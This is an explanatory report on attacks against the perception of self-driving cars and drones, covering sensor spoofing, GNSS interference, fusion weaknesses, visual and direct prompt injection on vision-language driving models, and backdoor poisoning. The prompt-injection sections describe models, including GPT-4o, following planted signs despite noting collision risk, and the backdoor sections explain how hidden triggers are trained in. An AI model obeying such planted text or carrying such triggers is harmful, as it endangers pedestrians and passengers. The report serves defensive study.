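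Some vehicles and drones use thermal cameras to detect people in darkness or fog. A University of Florida team used other heat sources to mislead these cameras without touching them, according to heise online's *Study*. In driving tests at up to 40 kilometres per hour, the attack made the system miss pedestrians up to 100 per cent of the time and created false obstacles 91 per cent of the time. The effects lasted for minutes after the attack ended. The team traced the problem to the way the cameras even out their images and proposed three changes to that processing.

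### How false satellite signals shift a position

A satellite receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive. For each satellite i, it measures

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position and b is the error in the receiver's clock. Measurements from four satellites are enough to find the three coordinates of x and the clock error. An error of 0.1 microseconds in one arrival time changes that measurement by 30 metres. If every signal arrives late by the same amount, the receiver gets the time wrong but the position right. Unequal delays shift the position.

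Satellite navigation signals are weak, so a nearby transmitter with a much stronger signal can block them (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airline trade association IATA, states that pilots usually notice jamming at once because their systems stop receiving signals. Spoofing can give them a false position without warning, and IATA considers it the greater safety risk.

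### Interference with aircraft and ships

IATA measures signal losses from data that aircraft record automatically, so its count does not depend on pilot reports. The rate rose from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1. The count captures jamming better than spoofing, because a spoofed receiver can continue to report a position. IATA is still developing a separate measure for spoofing.

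Spoofing figures currently depend mainly on incident reports. In its annual safety report, IATA (2026) found that reported spoofing incidents were 193 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2023, while reports of jamming were 67 per cent higher. Better reporting may explain part of the increase, but many cases still go unreported. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites a regional report by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, that counted 10,497 spoofing reports over the 21 months to September 2024. A separate ICAO working group estimated that about 41,000 flights encountered spoofing in one month of that period. The second figure is far higher, though the two cover different datasets.

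Interference can set off false terrain warnings, disable collision-avoidance equipment and make an aircraft broadcast the wrong position. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. Crews can still navigate by radio beacons, inertial sensors and instructions from air traffic control. IATA's director general says this redundancy keeps flights safe.

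Interference also affected more than 10,000 ships in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first, according to ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026). After the war with Iran began in February 2026, the tracking company Windward recorded about 978,000 jamming events worldwide in the first quarter, 98 per cent of them in the Gulf. It counted more than 1,100 affected vessels there, so a single ship could account for hundreds of events.

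By 12 April, interference in the region was "sporadic and localised", according to JMIC (2026), a maritime information centre that advises merchant ships. It worsened again in May, when tracking data placed about 120 ships inland near Abu Dhabi, according to Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026). The article calls this jamming, but false positions are more typical of spoofing. Interference has also affected ships far from any war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a night in January when seven ships approaching Long Beach made radio calls during an episode of interference.

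These figures matter for automated craft because human crews provide much of the backup. An experienced crew on a single ship may be able to navigate the Strait of Hormuz by sight, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). This becomes harder when ships broadcast false positions to one another, so that every display shows vessels in the wrong places. A ship without a crew needs other sensors to replace the lookout, and software that detects when satellite positioning is no longer reliable and stops using it.

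Software can easily reject some false positions by comparing reported speed with change in position. The ships near Abu Dhabi reported nearly 50 knots while their location stayed the same, but a ship at that speed covers about 1.5 kilometres a minute. A spoofer who shifts the position slowly can pass this check. A robotaxi can also check its position by matching its lidar scan to a stored map, although false lidar returns can distort the match.

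### The argument for several sensors

Developers often answer an attack on one sensor by pointing to the others. Their argument depends on three premises:

1. Sensors fail independently, so they rarely make the same mistake at the same time.
2. An attacker can reach only one of them.
3. When the sensors disagree, the fusion software resolves the conflict correctly.

If all three conditions hold, the protection is considerable. If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 cases. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) gives the argument some experimental support. It found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect on vehicles with several sensors. However, it also identified lidar as critical to the whole system's security, so extra sensors do not protect equally against attacks on every sensor.

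### Do sensors fail independently?

Sensors that use different physics fail independently more often than two cameras side by side, but they still share some weaknesses. For example, thick fog can impair both a camera and a lidar. If one pedestrian in 1,000 appears in conditions where both sensors fail, the two together miss at least one in 1,000, ten times the figure above.

An attacker can search for one shape that misleads both detectors at once, much as a smuggler might against a two-view baggage scanner. Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhu and others in which objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar together and got past redundancy checks. Adding sensors makes such a shape harder to find, but the sensors' error rates on ordinary roads don't indicate how often they will fail together under attack.

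### Can an attacker reach only one sensor?

An object on the road is in view of every sensor facing it, so the attacker doesn't need separate access to each one. False signals are harder to coordinate because they must match in place and time. Khan and colleagues simulated such an attack by adding a pedestrian's image and a matching cluster of lidar points to recorded driving data. The software detected the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

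The simulated attack by Khan and colleagues is weak evidence against fusion. They used PointPillars, which they list among the detectors that rely on lidar, so the false lidar points might have fooled it without the altered image. They also inserted the false data directly instead of transmitting signals. The simulation left out haze, camera filters and the precise timing needed to place lidar points, and they do not claim that the attack would work under all real conditions.

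Someone standing next to the car may also be able to reach both sensors. In a 2026 study, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich altered the direction from which light reached the lidar and camera of a research vehicle, according to USENIX. A 20-degree shift would make an object 30 metres straight ahead appear about 10 metres to one side. The shift seriously disrupted lane detection and the use of lidar to track the vehicle's own movement. The team warns that this could send a car into the opposite lane.

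Detectors remained almost as confident as before, because the objects still looked normal and only their positions were wrong. A monitor that flags low confidence would therefore miss the attack. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to touch the sensor, but that sensors are accessible from outside the car. An operator can reduce this risk by inspecting vehicles before they leave the depot, but this does not prevent tampering during a trip.

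### Does fusion resolve conflicts correctly?

Any simple rule for combining two sensors favours one kind of attacker. If a car brakes whenever either the camera or the lidar reports an obstacle, an attacker must deceive both to hide a pedestrian, but only one to make the car brake for nothing. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, the reverse is true. If radar is added and two of the three sensors must agree, either attack requires deceiving two sensors, provided that all three can normally detect the object.

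The software also has to decide whether two sensors have detected the same object. In late fusion, each sensor's software finds objects separately, and a later step matches a lidar box L with a camera box C if

IoU( Proj(L), C ) > τ

Here Proj draws the three-dimensional lidar box on the flat camera image. IoU is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, and τ is a threshold. Drawing the box on the image discards its distance. Suppose the camera detects a car 30 metres away, while false lidar points indicate a car of the same size at 25 metres. In the image, the nearer box is 1.2 times as wide and as tall, so if the boxes have the same centre, the IoU is about 0.69. That passes a threshold of 0.5, so the software treats the two detections as one car.

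Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, found that earlier lidar spoofing attacks could not disrupt camera-lidar fusion, which supports the case for several sensors. They then exploited a weakness in fusion by placing false lidar points behind or in front of a real object, as seen from the camera. The two sensors still seemed to agree, even though the attacker had deceived only the lidar.

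Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the attack worked on six perception designs, three of which combined camera and lidar. A fusion system can therefore fail even if the attacker can interfere with only one sensor.

Fusion can also fail because sensors report at different rates. Many drones use fast motion sensors to control their orientation and slower satellite readings to correct their estimated position. In another study listed by USENIX, Han and Kim found that a false gyroscope reading affects the controls immediately, but the position software detects no conflict until new satellite readings arrive. Their attack steered drones into a target area 10 metres in radius more than 85 per cent of the time, and it also worked on real drones. In cars, someone with access to the internal network could alter the timestamps so that the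 software combines a current camera image with an old lidar scan. That would be a computer intrusion, which better image recognition would not solve.

### Few tests on real roads

Researchers have tested little of this outside simulators and recorded data, according to an April 2026 review by Khan and colleagues. They sorted 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 into 20 attack methods. Only seven studies examined systems that combine sensors, and four of those coordinated an attack on several sensors. Fifteen studies included real-world tests, and fewer covered varied weather and lighting. None followed an attack that gradually degraded a vehicle's perception over a long period.

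Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage of coordinated-attack tests partly to cost. Testing such an attack requires synchronised equipment, a closed track and a vehicle whose fusion software the researchers can inspect, and few universities have all three. Most lidar and radar studies assumed a white-box attacker, who knows the system's internal workings, so the reported success rates may overstate the danger from outsiders. Without coordinated tests, however, researchers may miss weaknesses that a well-equipped attacker could find.

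The review also found that many researchers recommend sensor fusion without testing it against their own attack. Sixteen of the 48 studies proposed a defence designed for several sensors. A manufacturer would need to repeat each attack on its complete system to find out whether the other sensors correct the error.

### Checking whether sensors agree

Some checks use data from only one sensor. A solid object blocks laser pulses, so a defence called CARLO looks for patterns of blocked and unblocked points that a real object could not produce. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* describes a check that compares detections over time, because a false object may jump about in ways that a real one does not. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate for a validator tested against their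 own false-shadow attack on lidar. But Hallyburton's attack got past CARLO and two other specialised defences.

Other checks compare sensors with one another. *What Would Trojans Do?* proposes a monitor that estimates how likely a disagreement between sensors is under normal conditions. It also proposes tracking objects separately with each sensor before combining the results. Separate tracking stops one corrupted sensor from changing another sensor's evidence.

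A check works only if it compares signals that the attacker has not altered consistently. Calipari and colleagues propose looking for physical traces of tampering and for contradictions in the scene. If someone shifted the camera and lidar by the same angle, the two would still agree, but they might conflict with the wheel sensors or a stored map. Duke University's *WARNING* (2022) suggests countering Hallyburton's attack with cameras that measure depth, or by sharing data with nearby cars. Depth cameras would let the car compare distances between sensors, although repeating patterns can also cause false depth readings.

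Cars that share data are exposed to another kind of attack, because a compromised car could send them false warnings. Ka, Yeke and colleagues at Purdue University built a detector for fake emergency-braking messages. In simulation it caught 88.3 per cent of them, with a false alarm rate of 0.9 per cent, and reduced the average severity of braking by 75 per cent. The detector limits how hard the car brakes even when it fails to recognise a message as false.

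Every check needs some tolerance, because sensors never agree exactly, even when none is under attack. If a car compares its sensors 20 times a second and the check wrongly reports a conflict 0.1 per cent of the time, it will raise 72 false alarms an hour. Developers can require a conflict to last for a set time or exceed a certain size before it triggers an alarm, but an attacker can then try to stay below that limit. In tests by Asif and colleagues, an attacker with access to a drone's data stream made small changes to its satellite readings. Four intrusion detectors mostly raised no alarm, yet across the team's single-drone tests the landing point moved by up to about 11 metres.

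A monitor that correctly detects a conflict between sensors may still be unable to identify which one is wrong. A car can then slow down or stop safely, which is reasonable if it might have missed a pedestrian. A drone or an aircraft cannot always stop, so it needs another trustworthy way to navigate until it can land.

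## Written commands and tampered training data

In visual prompt injection, an attacker places words in a scene so that a vision-language model treats them as instructions. For example, someone might hold up a board telling cars to drive on. Checking whether a vehicle's sensors agree does not protect against this attack, because the board is really there and every camera records it correctly.

### Why a model can take a sign as an order

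A vision-language model in a vehicle receives a camera image I and a text prompt p from the operator, such as a question about what to do next. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the usual design as

y = f_l( f_v(I), f_t(p) )

Here f_v converts the image into lists of numbers, f_t does the same for the prompt, and the language model f_l combines them to produce the answer y. Because both inputs share a format, the model can connect words with things in the picture. It can therefore read a sign, but the image does not show who put the sign there or whether that person has authority over the car. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* that a model may treat any text in view as a command without checking where it came from.

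Written commands work differently from the stickers that made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. The stickers made the software misread a sign that a person would still recognize. A model reads a written command correctly, as a person would, but obeys the wrong author. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, describes this as a failure of "semantic authority" and notes that the sentence itself may be harmless. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, found that models with better perception responded more to both helpful and misleading text, so better reading doesn't solve the problem.

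Text can also mislead a model by presenting false evidence, even if it contains no command. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text in the image lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

### The CHAI experiments

Burbano and colleagues released CHAI in October 2025 and revised it in 2026. Their attacker can put a sign in the vehicle's view but cannot touch the vehicle or break into its computers. The attack is black-box, but the attacker can test signs on the same model beforehand and knows the operator's standing instructions to it. The researchers argue that such instructions often appear in product documents or leak.

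The attack searches for the wording and appearance π that maximise

Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ* ]

where g adds the sign to image Iᵢ, yᵢ* is the answer the attacker wants, and 1[…] counts one for each image in which the model gives that answer. Adding up over many images favours a sign that works from different viewpoints, much as expectation over transformation does for patterns.

The team tested the attack on three tasks. A drone had to choose an empty roof for an emergency landing instead of a crowded one. DriveLM, a research driving system, had to choose an action from six camera images of a real street. CloudTrack, a drone tracking system, had to find a police car, while the attacker wanted it to pick a different car. The attack's highest reported success rates were 72.8 per cent for landing, 81.8 per cent for driving and 95.5 per cent for tracking. The tracking figure comes from the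 paper's introduction, but the highest tracking result in its detailed tables is 92.5 per cent.

Those rates are for images used in the search. The next table shows how often two models gave the attacker's answer on new images.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
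| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

GPT-4o was better at reading signs than InternVL, a smaller open model, and was also easier to hijack. InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the driving cases without any sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

The wording mattered more than the appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, poorly chosen words succeeded 6 per cent of the time even with an optimised appearance. Well-chosen words in a plain style succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time, and the full search reached 72.8 per cent. The team also tested a meaningless pattern on a third model, LLaVA. The pattern succeeded in 10 per cent of cases when it covered 5.5 per cent of the image, and in 40 per cent when it covered 64 per cent.

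For a physical test, the researchers put a small robotic car behind another one, so that the correct command was to stop. They then added a printed sign with an instruction to go ahead. When shown photographs from the car's camera, GPT-4o gave the wrong command 87.8 and 92.5 per cent of the time for the two sign positions, compared with 4.3 per cent without a sign. InternVL's figures were 54.3 and 42.1 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent without a sign. GPT-4o's written explanation contained a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by the sign as a reason to proceed anyway.

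### What a commercial robotaxi adds

The models in these tests were general-purpose products that made decisions from camera images alone. A robotaxi such as Waymo's also has lidar, radar, a detailed map, dedicated planning software and remote staff. In the robotic-car test, a separate rule against driving into a detected obstacle would have kept the car from following the sign. An order to turn into the wrong street would be harder to catch, because that street may have no obstacles.

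*GridDriver* (2026) tests a driving model that accepts written navigation instructions, and gives some idea of how far the surroundings limit their effect. Reversing a turn instruction moved the planned path towards the new direction. Instructions to make impossible turns hardly changed the planned travel distance, but still shifted the path slightly to one side. The model therefore took account of the road layout but did not fully reject invalid instructions.

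Ling and colleagues note that slow responses currently keep most vision-language models out of safety-critical control, so they mainly assist other driving software. Their attack needs less knowledge than CHAI, because the attacker knows little more than the model's name and never sees the user's question. It succeeded in 70 to 98 per cent of cases across ten models in simulation, and in more than 80 per cent on a small ground vehicle. The tasks included answering questions as well as navigation, so these rates do not measure how often a car would act dangerously. Neither team tested a commercial robotaxi.

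### Attacks through the text prompt

An attacker who can reach the vehicle's text channel can send commands through it instead of putting them on a sign. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) calls this direct injection, as opposed to indirect injection through words in the scene. An attacker could do this, for example, through an ordinary computer intrusion into the system that sends tasks to the vehicle.

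In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested direct injection on driving models using 5,689 frames of recorded driving. Malicious text in the prompt left the models without a usable path in 12 to 51 per cent of frames (673 to 2,916). For the team's own model, the remaining paths were about as accurate as before, so the attack mostly denied service instead of steering the car. A vehicle would need a safe fallback for when the model produces no usable path.

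The team's defence briefly retrains the model to make its camera-based and lidar-based answers agree. It reduced the 2,916 failures to 32. But the researchers retrained the model on 32 samples from the test itself, so the result does not show how well the defence would work against an unfamiliar attack.

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models on garbled text, such as a badly transcribed voice command. The changes kept the command's meaning and affected only features such as capital letters, word order or spelling. In simulated drives, these changes pushed the car measurably off its normal path in up to 72 per cent of cases, and collisions increased. A simple filter that cleans up the text substantially reduced the problem.

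The models also write out their reasoning, but changes in the reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the path. A monitor that reads the reasoning could therefore approve a dangerous manoeuvre.

### Telling lawful signs from false ones

The simplest defence against false signs is to ignore all writing in the scene, but the vehicle then loses the information on genuine signs too. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) reports that a driving planner's compliance with road signs fell from 90.3 to 28.9 per cent, over 580 pairs of simulated drives, when the signs' identity was removed from its input. The planner still received the plates as obstacles, but not their meaning.

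The vehicle's map may include standard signs but usually omits temporary ones, and a police officer's handwritten board may follow no standard design. If an officer at a crash holds up a board sending traffic into the opposite lane, the car must obey, even though the manoeuvre would normally be illegal. A prankster with the same board could produce nearly the same image.

Burbano and colleagues point out that requiring a password or digital signature works in a home, where the trusted people are known, but not on a public street. Road workers and officers must be able to direct any car that arrives. A road authority could send signed notices of planned closures to vehicles, but an officer who has just reached a crash may not have had time to register one.

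The defence proposed by Chang and colleagues calls the model three times, first to list the text in the scene, then to decide whether it is a legitimate warning or a distraction, and finally to plan the action. In their street examples, an unprotected model followed an instruction in an advertisement to turn right and ignored a "Road Closed" sign. With the defence, it made the correct choice both times.

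Most of the measurements came from image editing and household tasks. In the editing tests, a filter that removed all embedded instructions stopped every misleading one and every helpful one. The three-step method followed more than 80 per cent of helpful instructions and fewer than 6 per cent of misleading ones. Against pixel changes designed with full knowledge of the model, it followed 34 to 56 per cent of misleading instructions. The method is also slower because it makes two extra calls. If each call took half a second, a car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel 14 metres during those two calls.

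The survey of embodied agents suggests limiting how far text in the scene can change an agent's behavior. The car could accept a new route from the officer's board if it also detects a blocked road, a police vehicle and other traffic following the detour. No board should be able to cancel the rule against hitting a pedestrian. If the evidence is incomplete, the car can stop and ask remote staff to look at the scene. A determined attacker could also fake a police vehicle, but that is harder and riskier than writing on cardboard.

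If a car obeys any sign that asks for more caution and demands proof only for riskier actions, a false warning can easily stop it. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) found the same conflict with spoken safety alerts. Instructions that stopped robots from reacting to false alerts also suppressed their response to real hazards. For a car, an occasional unnecessary stop is usually better than ignoring a real warning, provided that someone can quickly check the scene and let the car continue.

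### How a model learns a hidden trigger

The attacks described so far mislead a trained model. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data so that the model learns something wrong. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger appears, such as a mark on a sign.

To plant one, an attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training images and changes their labels. Training then minimises

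Σ L( f(x), y ) + Σ L( f(x ⊕ t), y* )

The first sum covers the clean images, where L is the error and y is the correct label. The second covers the altered images, where t is the trigger and y* is the attacker's label. If 200 of 10,000 images show a marked stop sign labelled as a speed limit, the mark always appears with the false label. The network can learn this link without getting worse at unmarked signs, because reducing one sum rarely increases the other. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) confirms that accuracy on clean images stays intact, so an ordinary test will not reveal the backdoor.

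*6DAttack* (2025) lists backdoors that make object detectors report nonexistent objects (appearing attacks), miss real ones (hiding attacks), or mislabel one object or everything in the image. An attacker who has planted a backdoor doesn't need to find an existing weakness in the model.

### Results for driving models and X-ray detectors

In one physical test described in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), a model with a backdoor read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a 100 km/h speed limit sign. The test resembles the earlier sticker attacks, but a model without the backdoor would not be expected to respond to that particular sticker. *6DAttack* cites a 2022 attack on lane detection as the first physical backdoor of its kind.

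*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) used graffiti in the scene and text in another language as triggers because they blend into real driving scenes. The poisoned model scored better than the clean one on most ordinary measures, so a buyer comparing test scores might have preferred it. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used reflections, which look unremarkable in road footage.

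Scanning a model for backdoors is difficult because the scan has to reconstruct the trigger. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), attackers can train a backdoor to respond only to one precise pattern, so a scan that finds a similar pattern will still miss it. Defenders can instead check each incoming image. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* describes earlier methods of doing this as inadequate against attacks that make false objects appear or real ones vanish, and proposes a new method.

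There appears to be no published backdoor test on a baggage X-ray detector. The closest work is *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024), which uses the transparency layer in some image files to show people one picture and software another. Its examples include an airport scan that a chatbot described as containing a revolver. Someone checking training images by eye could approve such a file without noticing the hidden picture. Developers can prevent this by removing the transparency layer before anyone reviews or labels the images.

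The example did not involve training a baggage detector on altered scans. A physical trigger for such a detector would also have to show up under X-rays, so a printed mark would not work.

### Who would have to be compromised

A traveller or pedestrian cannot plant a backdoor alone, because someone needs access to the training data or the model before it goes into use. Someone must also put the trigger in front of the sensor later. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) distinguishes attackers who can change only the data from those who control the training.

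| Point of access | What an attacker could change | Systems exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Public image collection | Images and labels | Research detectors, and any product trained on the collection |
| Labelling contractor | Labels and boxes | Baggage detectors and driving models |
| Checkpoint or vehicle fleet that returns images | New examples for retraining | Models updated from operating data |
| Outside company that trains the model | Data, training method and finished parameters | Any model the company delivers |
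| Supplier of a base model or add-on | Parameters that the buyer builds on | Mainly vision-language models in vehicles and drones |

Many research detectors for baggage are trained on the same few public datasets, such as the eight listed in *Enhancing Prohibited Item Detection through X-ray-Specific Augmentation* (2024), so tampering with one dataset could affect many detectors. It would affect detectors at working checkpoints only if the manufacturer had used that dataset, which outsiders usually cannot find out.

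Developers of self-driving systems who build on another company's vision-language model risk inheriting a hidden backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, a backdoor that stays inactive until the buyer adapts the downloaded model to a new task. In one test before customisation, the trigger worked 0.10 per cent of the time, the same as in a clean model. Buyers therefore need to repeat their security tests on the customised model and record where its data and parameters came from, so that they can trace a fault to its supplier.

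## When a fooled model leads to a harmful outcome

An attack succeeds at the component level if the targeted model gives the wrong output, for example when a detector misses a stop sign in a video frame. It succeeds at the system level if the whole system then does the wrong thing, such as driving past the stop line. Most published success rates are component-level.

Researchers have tested three claims that a sceptic could use to argue from this gap that published attacks matter little in practice, and each holds for some systems and fails for others. The first is that errors in single frames have no effect because the tracker and planner smooth them out. The second is that attacks designed on research models rarely work on commercial ones. The third is that another sensor, a map or a person will correct any error that still gets through.

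### Stop signs that fooled the detector but not the car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested five pairings of a detector with a published attack designed to hide objects from it. They printed full-size altered stop signs, placed them at the roadside and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. For each stretch of road, they measured how often the detector missed the sign. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner and control software, randomly deleting its stop-sign detections at the measured rates.

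The most effective of the five attacks had a component-level success rate of 71.2 per cent, and the average was about 45 per cent. Yet none of them caused the simulated car to run the stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The main reason is the distance the car needs to stop, which is

v² / (2a)

where v is its speed and a is how hard it brakes. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, this is 15 metres. To cause a violation, the attack must therefore make the tracker lose the sign, or never confirm it, before the car is 15 metres away. Under one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 20 and 15 metres. If a tracker drops a sign only after six misses in a row, and each miss is independent, the chance that six particular frames are all misses is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million.

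The 71.2 per cent figure also makes the attack look stronger than it was. It is an average over nine stretches of road, and in the five farthest, beyond 20 metres, the detector could not find an unaltered sign either. In the four nearer stretches, it missed the altered sign 35 per cent of the time on average, compared with 24 per cent for an unaltered one. The car stopped partly because the attack had little effect within 20 metres, so this result is weak evidence that a car can withstand a strong attack.

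### An attack designed around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attack methods to work best at the distances that determine whether the car stops. Across six combinations of detector and speed, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70 per cent. In tests of one redesigned sign at 35 mph, the detector missed the sign in 93 per cent of frames between 20 and 25 metres, up from 12 per cent, and the car failed to stop in all ten runs.

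The same attack was much less effective at 25 mph. It caused no violations until the researchers modified it again, and even then it succeeded in only one in ten runs. A slower car can start braking closer to the sign, where the attack was weaker, so driving slowly near junctions gives some protection.

The original finding of no violations also depended on hard braking. The team repeated the 35 mph test with one of the original attacks, three tracker settings and two braking rates. When the car braked at 6 metres per second squared, the attack again caused no violations. At a gentler 3.4, it caused violations in 20 to 50 per cent of runs, because the car needed 36 metres to stop instead of 20. An altered sign that is harmless to a car that brakes hard can therefore be dangerous to one that uses the same detector but brakes more gently.

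The result for stop signs does not apply to pedestrians. In another simulation, the team used an earlier T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors. The original pattern caused the car to hit the pedestrian in about 47 per cent of runs, and a redesigned version raised this to 82 per cent. The original already worked well at the distances where the car had to start braking. For example, one detector missed the pedestrian in 86 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

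The simulated stop-sign tests may understate the danger in one respect, because they deleted detections independently of one another. On a real road, the light and viewing angle change gradually, so misses are likely to come in runs, which makes the tracker more likely to drop the sign.

### Tests on four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), largely the same team, tested the second step of the sceptic's argument, about commercial software. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from best-selling US brands. One recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits and one both, which gave five functions to test. For each function, they made six altered signs, using three published hiding attacks and two research detectors.

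Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any of three runs, and the other two succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers' tests of transfer attacks. This supports the sceptic's claim that attacks designed on research models usually fail on commercial ones.

However, both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car. Two of the six altered stop signs defeated it completely, so the low overall average understates the risk to that car. The success rates in the original papers were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car, while one with a reported rate of 18.9 per cent was one of the two that succeeded. A manufacturer therefore has to test its own system instead of relying on averages from research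 models.

The tests took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. The researchers checked whether the car displayed the sign, not whether it braked. They ran each combination only three times, so a sign that failed every time could still work fairly often. However, 84 failures across the 28 combinations make a high overall success rate very unlikely.

The team estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the US cars with sign recognition sold in 2023. That estimate is too generous, because it counts every model from five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

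### How remembering a sign changes the odds

The researchers found that some cars keep a sign in memory much longer than an ordinary tracker, which typically drops an object within three seconds. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory every time, and dropped it only after passing its position.

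This makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Suppose that a car has ten separate moments at which it could detect and remember a sign, and that the results are independent. A hiding attack has to succeed at all ten. If it succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each moment, its chance of hiding the sign from the whole system is

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, or 35 per cent.

An appearing attack has to succeed only once. Even if it works just 10 per cent of the time at each moment, its chance of making the car remember a false sign is

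1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, or 65 per cent.

Wang and colleagues turn this reasoning into two measures of system-level success:

hiding = ∏ fᵢ^(d/(nvt))

appearing = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

- d is the distance over which the detector can normally find the sign, divided into n equal stretches.
- fᵢ is the attack's component-level success rate in stretch i.
- v is the car's speed.
- t is the time the car needs to detect and remember a sign.
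- ∏ means that the results for all n stretches are multiplied together.

The car has d/(vt) moments in all, so the exponent is the number of moments in each stretch.

By this measure, most of the published hiding attacks look weak even when the attacker knows the model. One fell from an average of 57 per cent over all distances to 6.6 per cent, another from 48 to 5.2 per cent, and a third from 87 to 45 per cent. For transfer attacks, the average fell from 39 to 13 per cent. One research team's hiding attack had seemed more effective than its appearing attack when measured by the share of frames, but the new measures reversed this order. In transfer tests, for example, the appearing attack scored 64 per cent and the hiding attack 12 per cent.

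The formula also suggests that the low speed of the car-park tests made the attacks less likely to succeed. If a sign is visible from 50 metres and each moment lasts one second, a car at 5 mph has about 22 chances to store it in memory, while one at 30 mph has fewer than four. A hiding attack that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each moment would then work on 9 per cent of approaches at 5 mph and 68 per cent at 30 mph. Attacks that failed in the car park might therefore succeed more often on an ordinary road.

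These estimates depend heavily on t, which the team did not measure precisely. Its experiments show only that one second is long enough, so the team averaged the results over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second. For a sign visible from 30 metres at 30 mph, the same 90 per cent attack would succeed 79 per cent of the time if t is one second, but less than 1 per cent if t is 0.05 seconds.

It is also doubtful that the moments are independent. The same detector views the same pattern in nearly the same light throughout the car's approach, so an attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next. Suppose that a pattern works perfectly on nine days out of ten and fails completely on the tenth because of the weather. Its average success at each moment is still 90 per cent, but it hides the sign on 90 per cent of approaches, not the 35 per cent that independence would imply. If an appearing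 attack works only on one day in ten, it succeeds on 10 per cent of approaches, not 65. Assuming independence therefore probably understates the success of hiding attacks and overstates that of appearing attacks.

The tests on commercial cars fit this criticism. Each altered sign fooled a given car in either all three runs or none, which suggests that the match between the pattern and the car's software mattered more than moment-to-moment chance. Sign memory also does not explain which car was vulnerable, because the only car without it resisted all six altered stop signs and the car that was fooled had it.

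There is better evidence that memory helps appearing attacks. The false stop sign that Ma and colleagues tested outdoors worked in fewer than half of the frames at night, but they argue that a car with sign memory would still be deceived on every approach. When they tested production cars, they drove away and cleared the memory after each run so that a remembered sign could not inflate the next result. Storing signs reduces the risk of missing a real one but makes a brief false detection last longer.

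### Errors that build up over a drive

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions affect what its sensors record next. A car that drifts left, for example, gets a different view of the road, which may help it recover or lead to a larger error. Tests on stored images cannot measure either effect.

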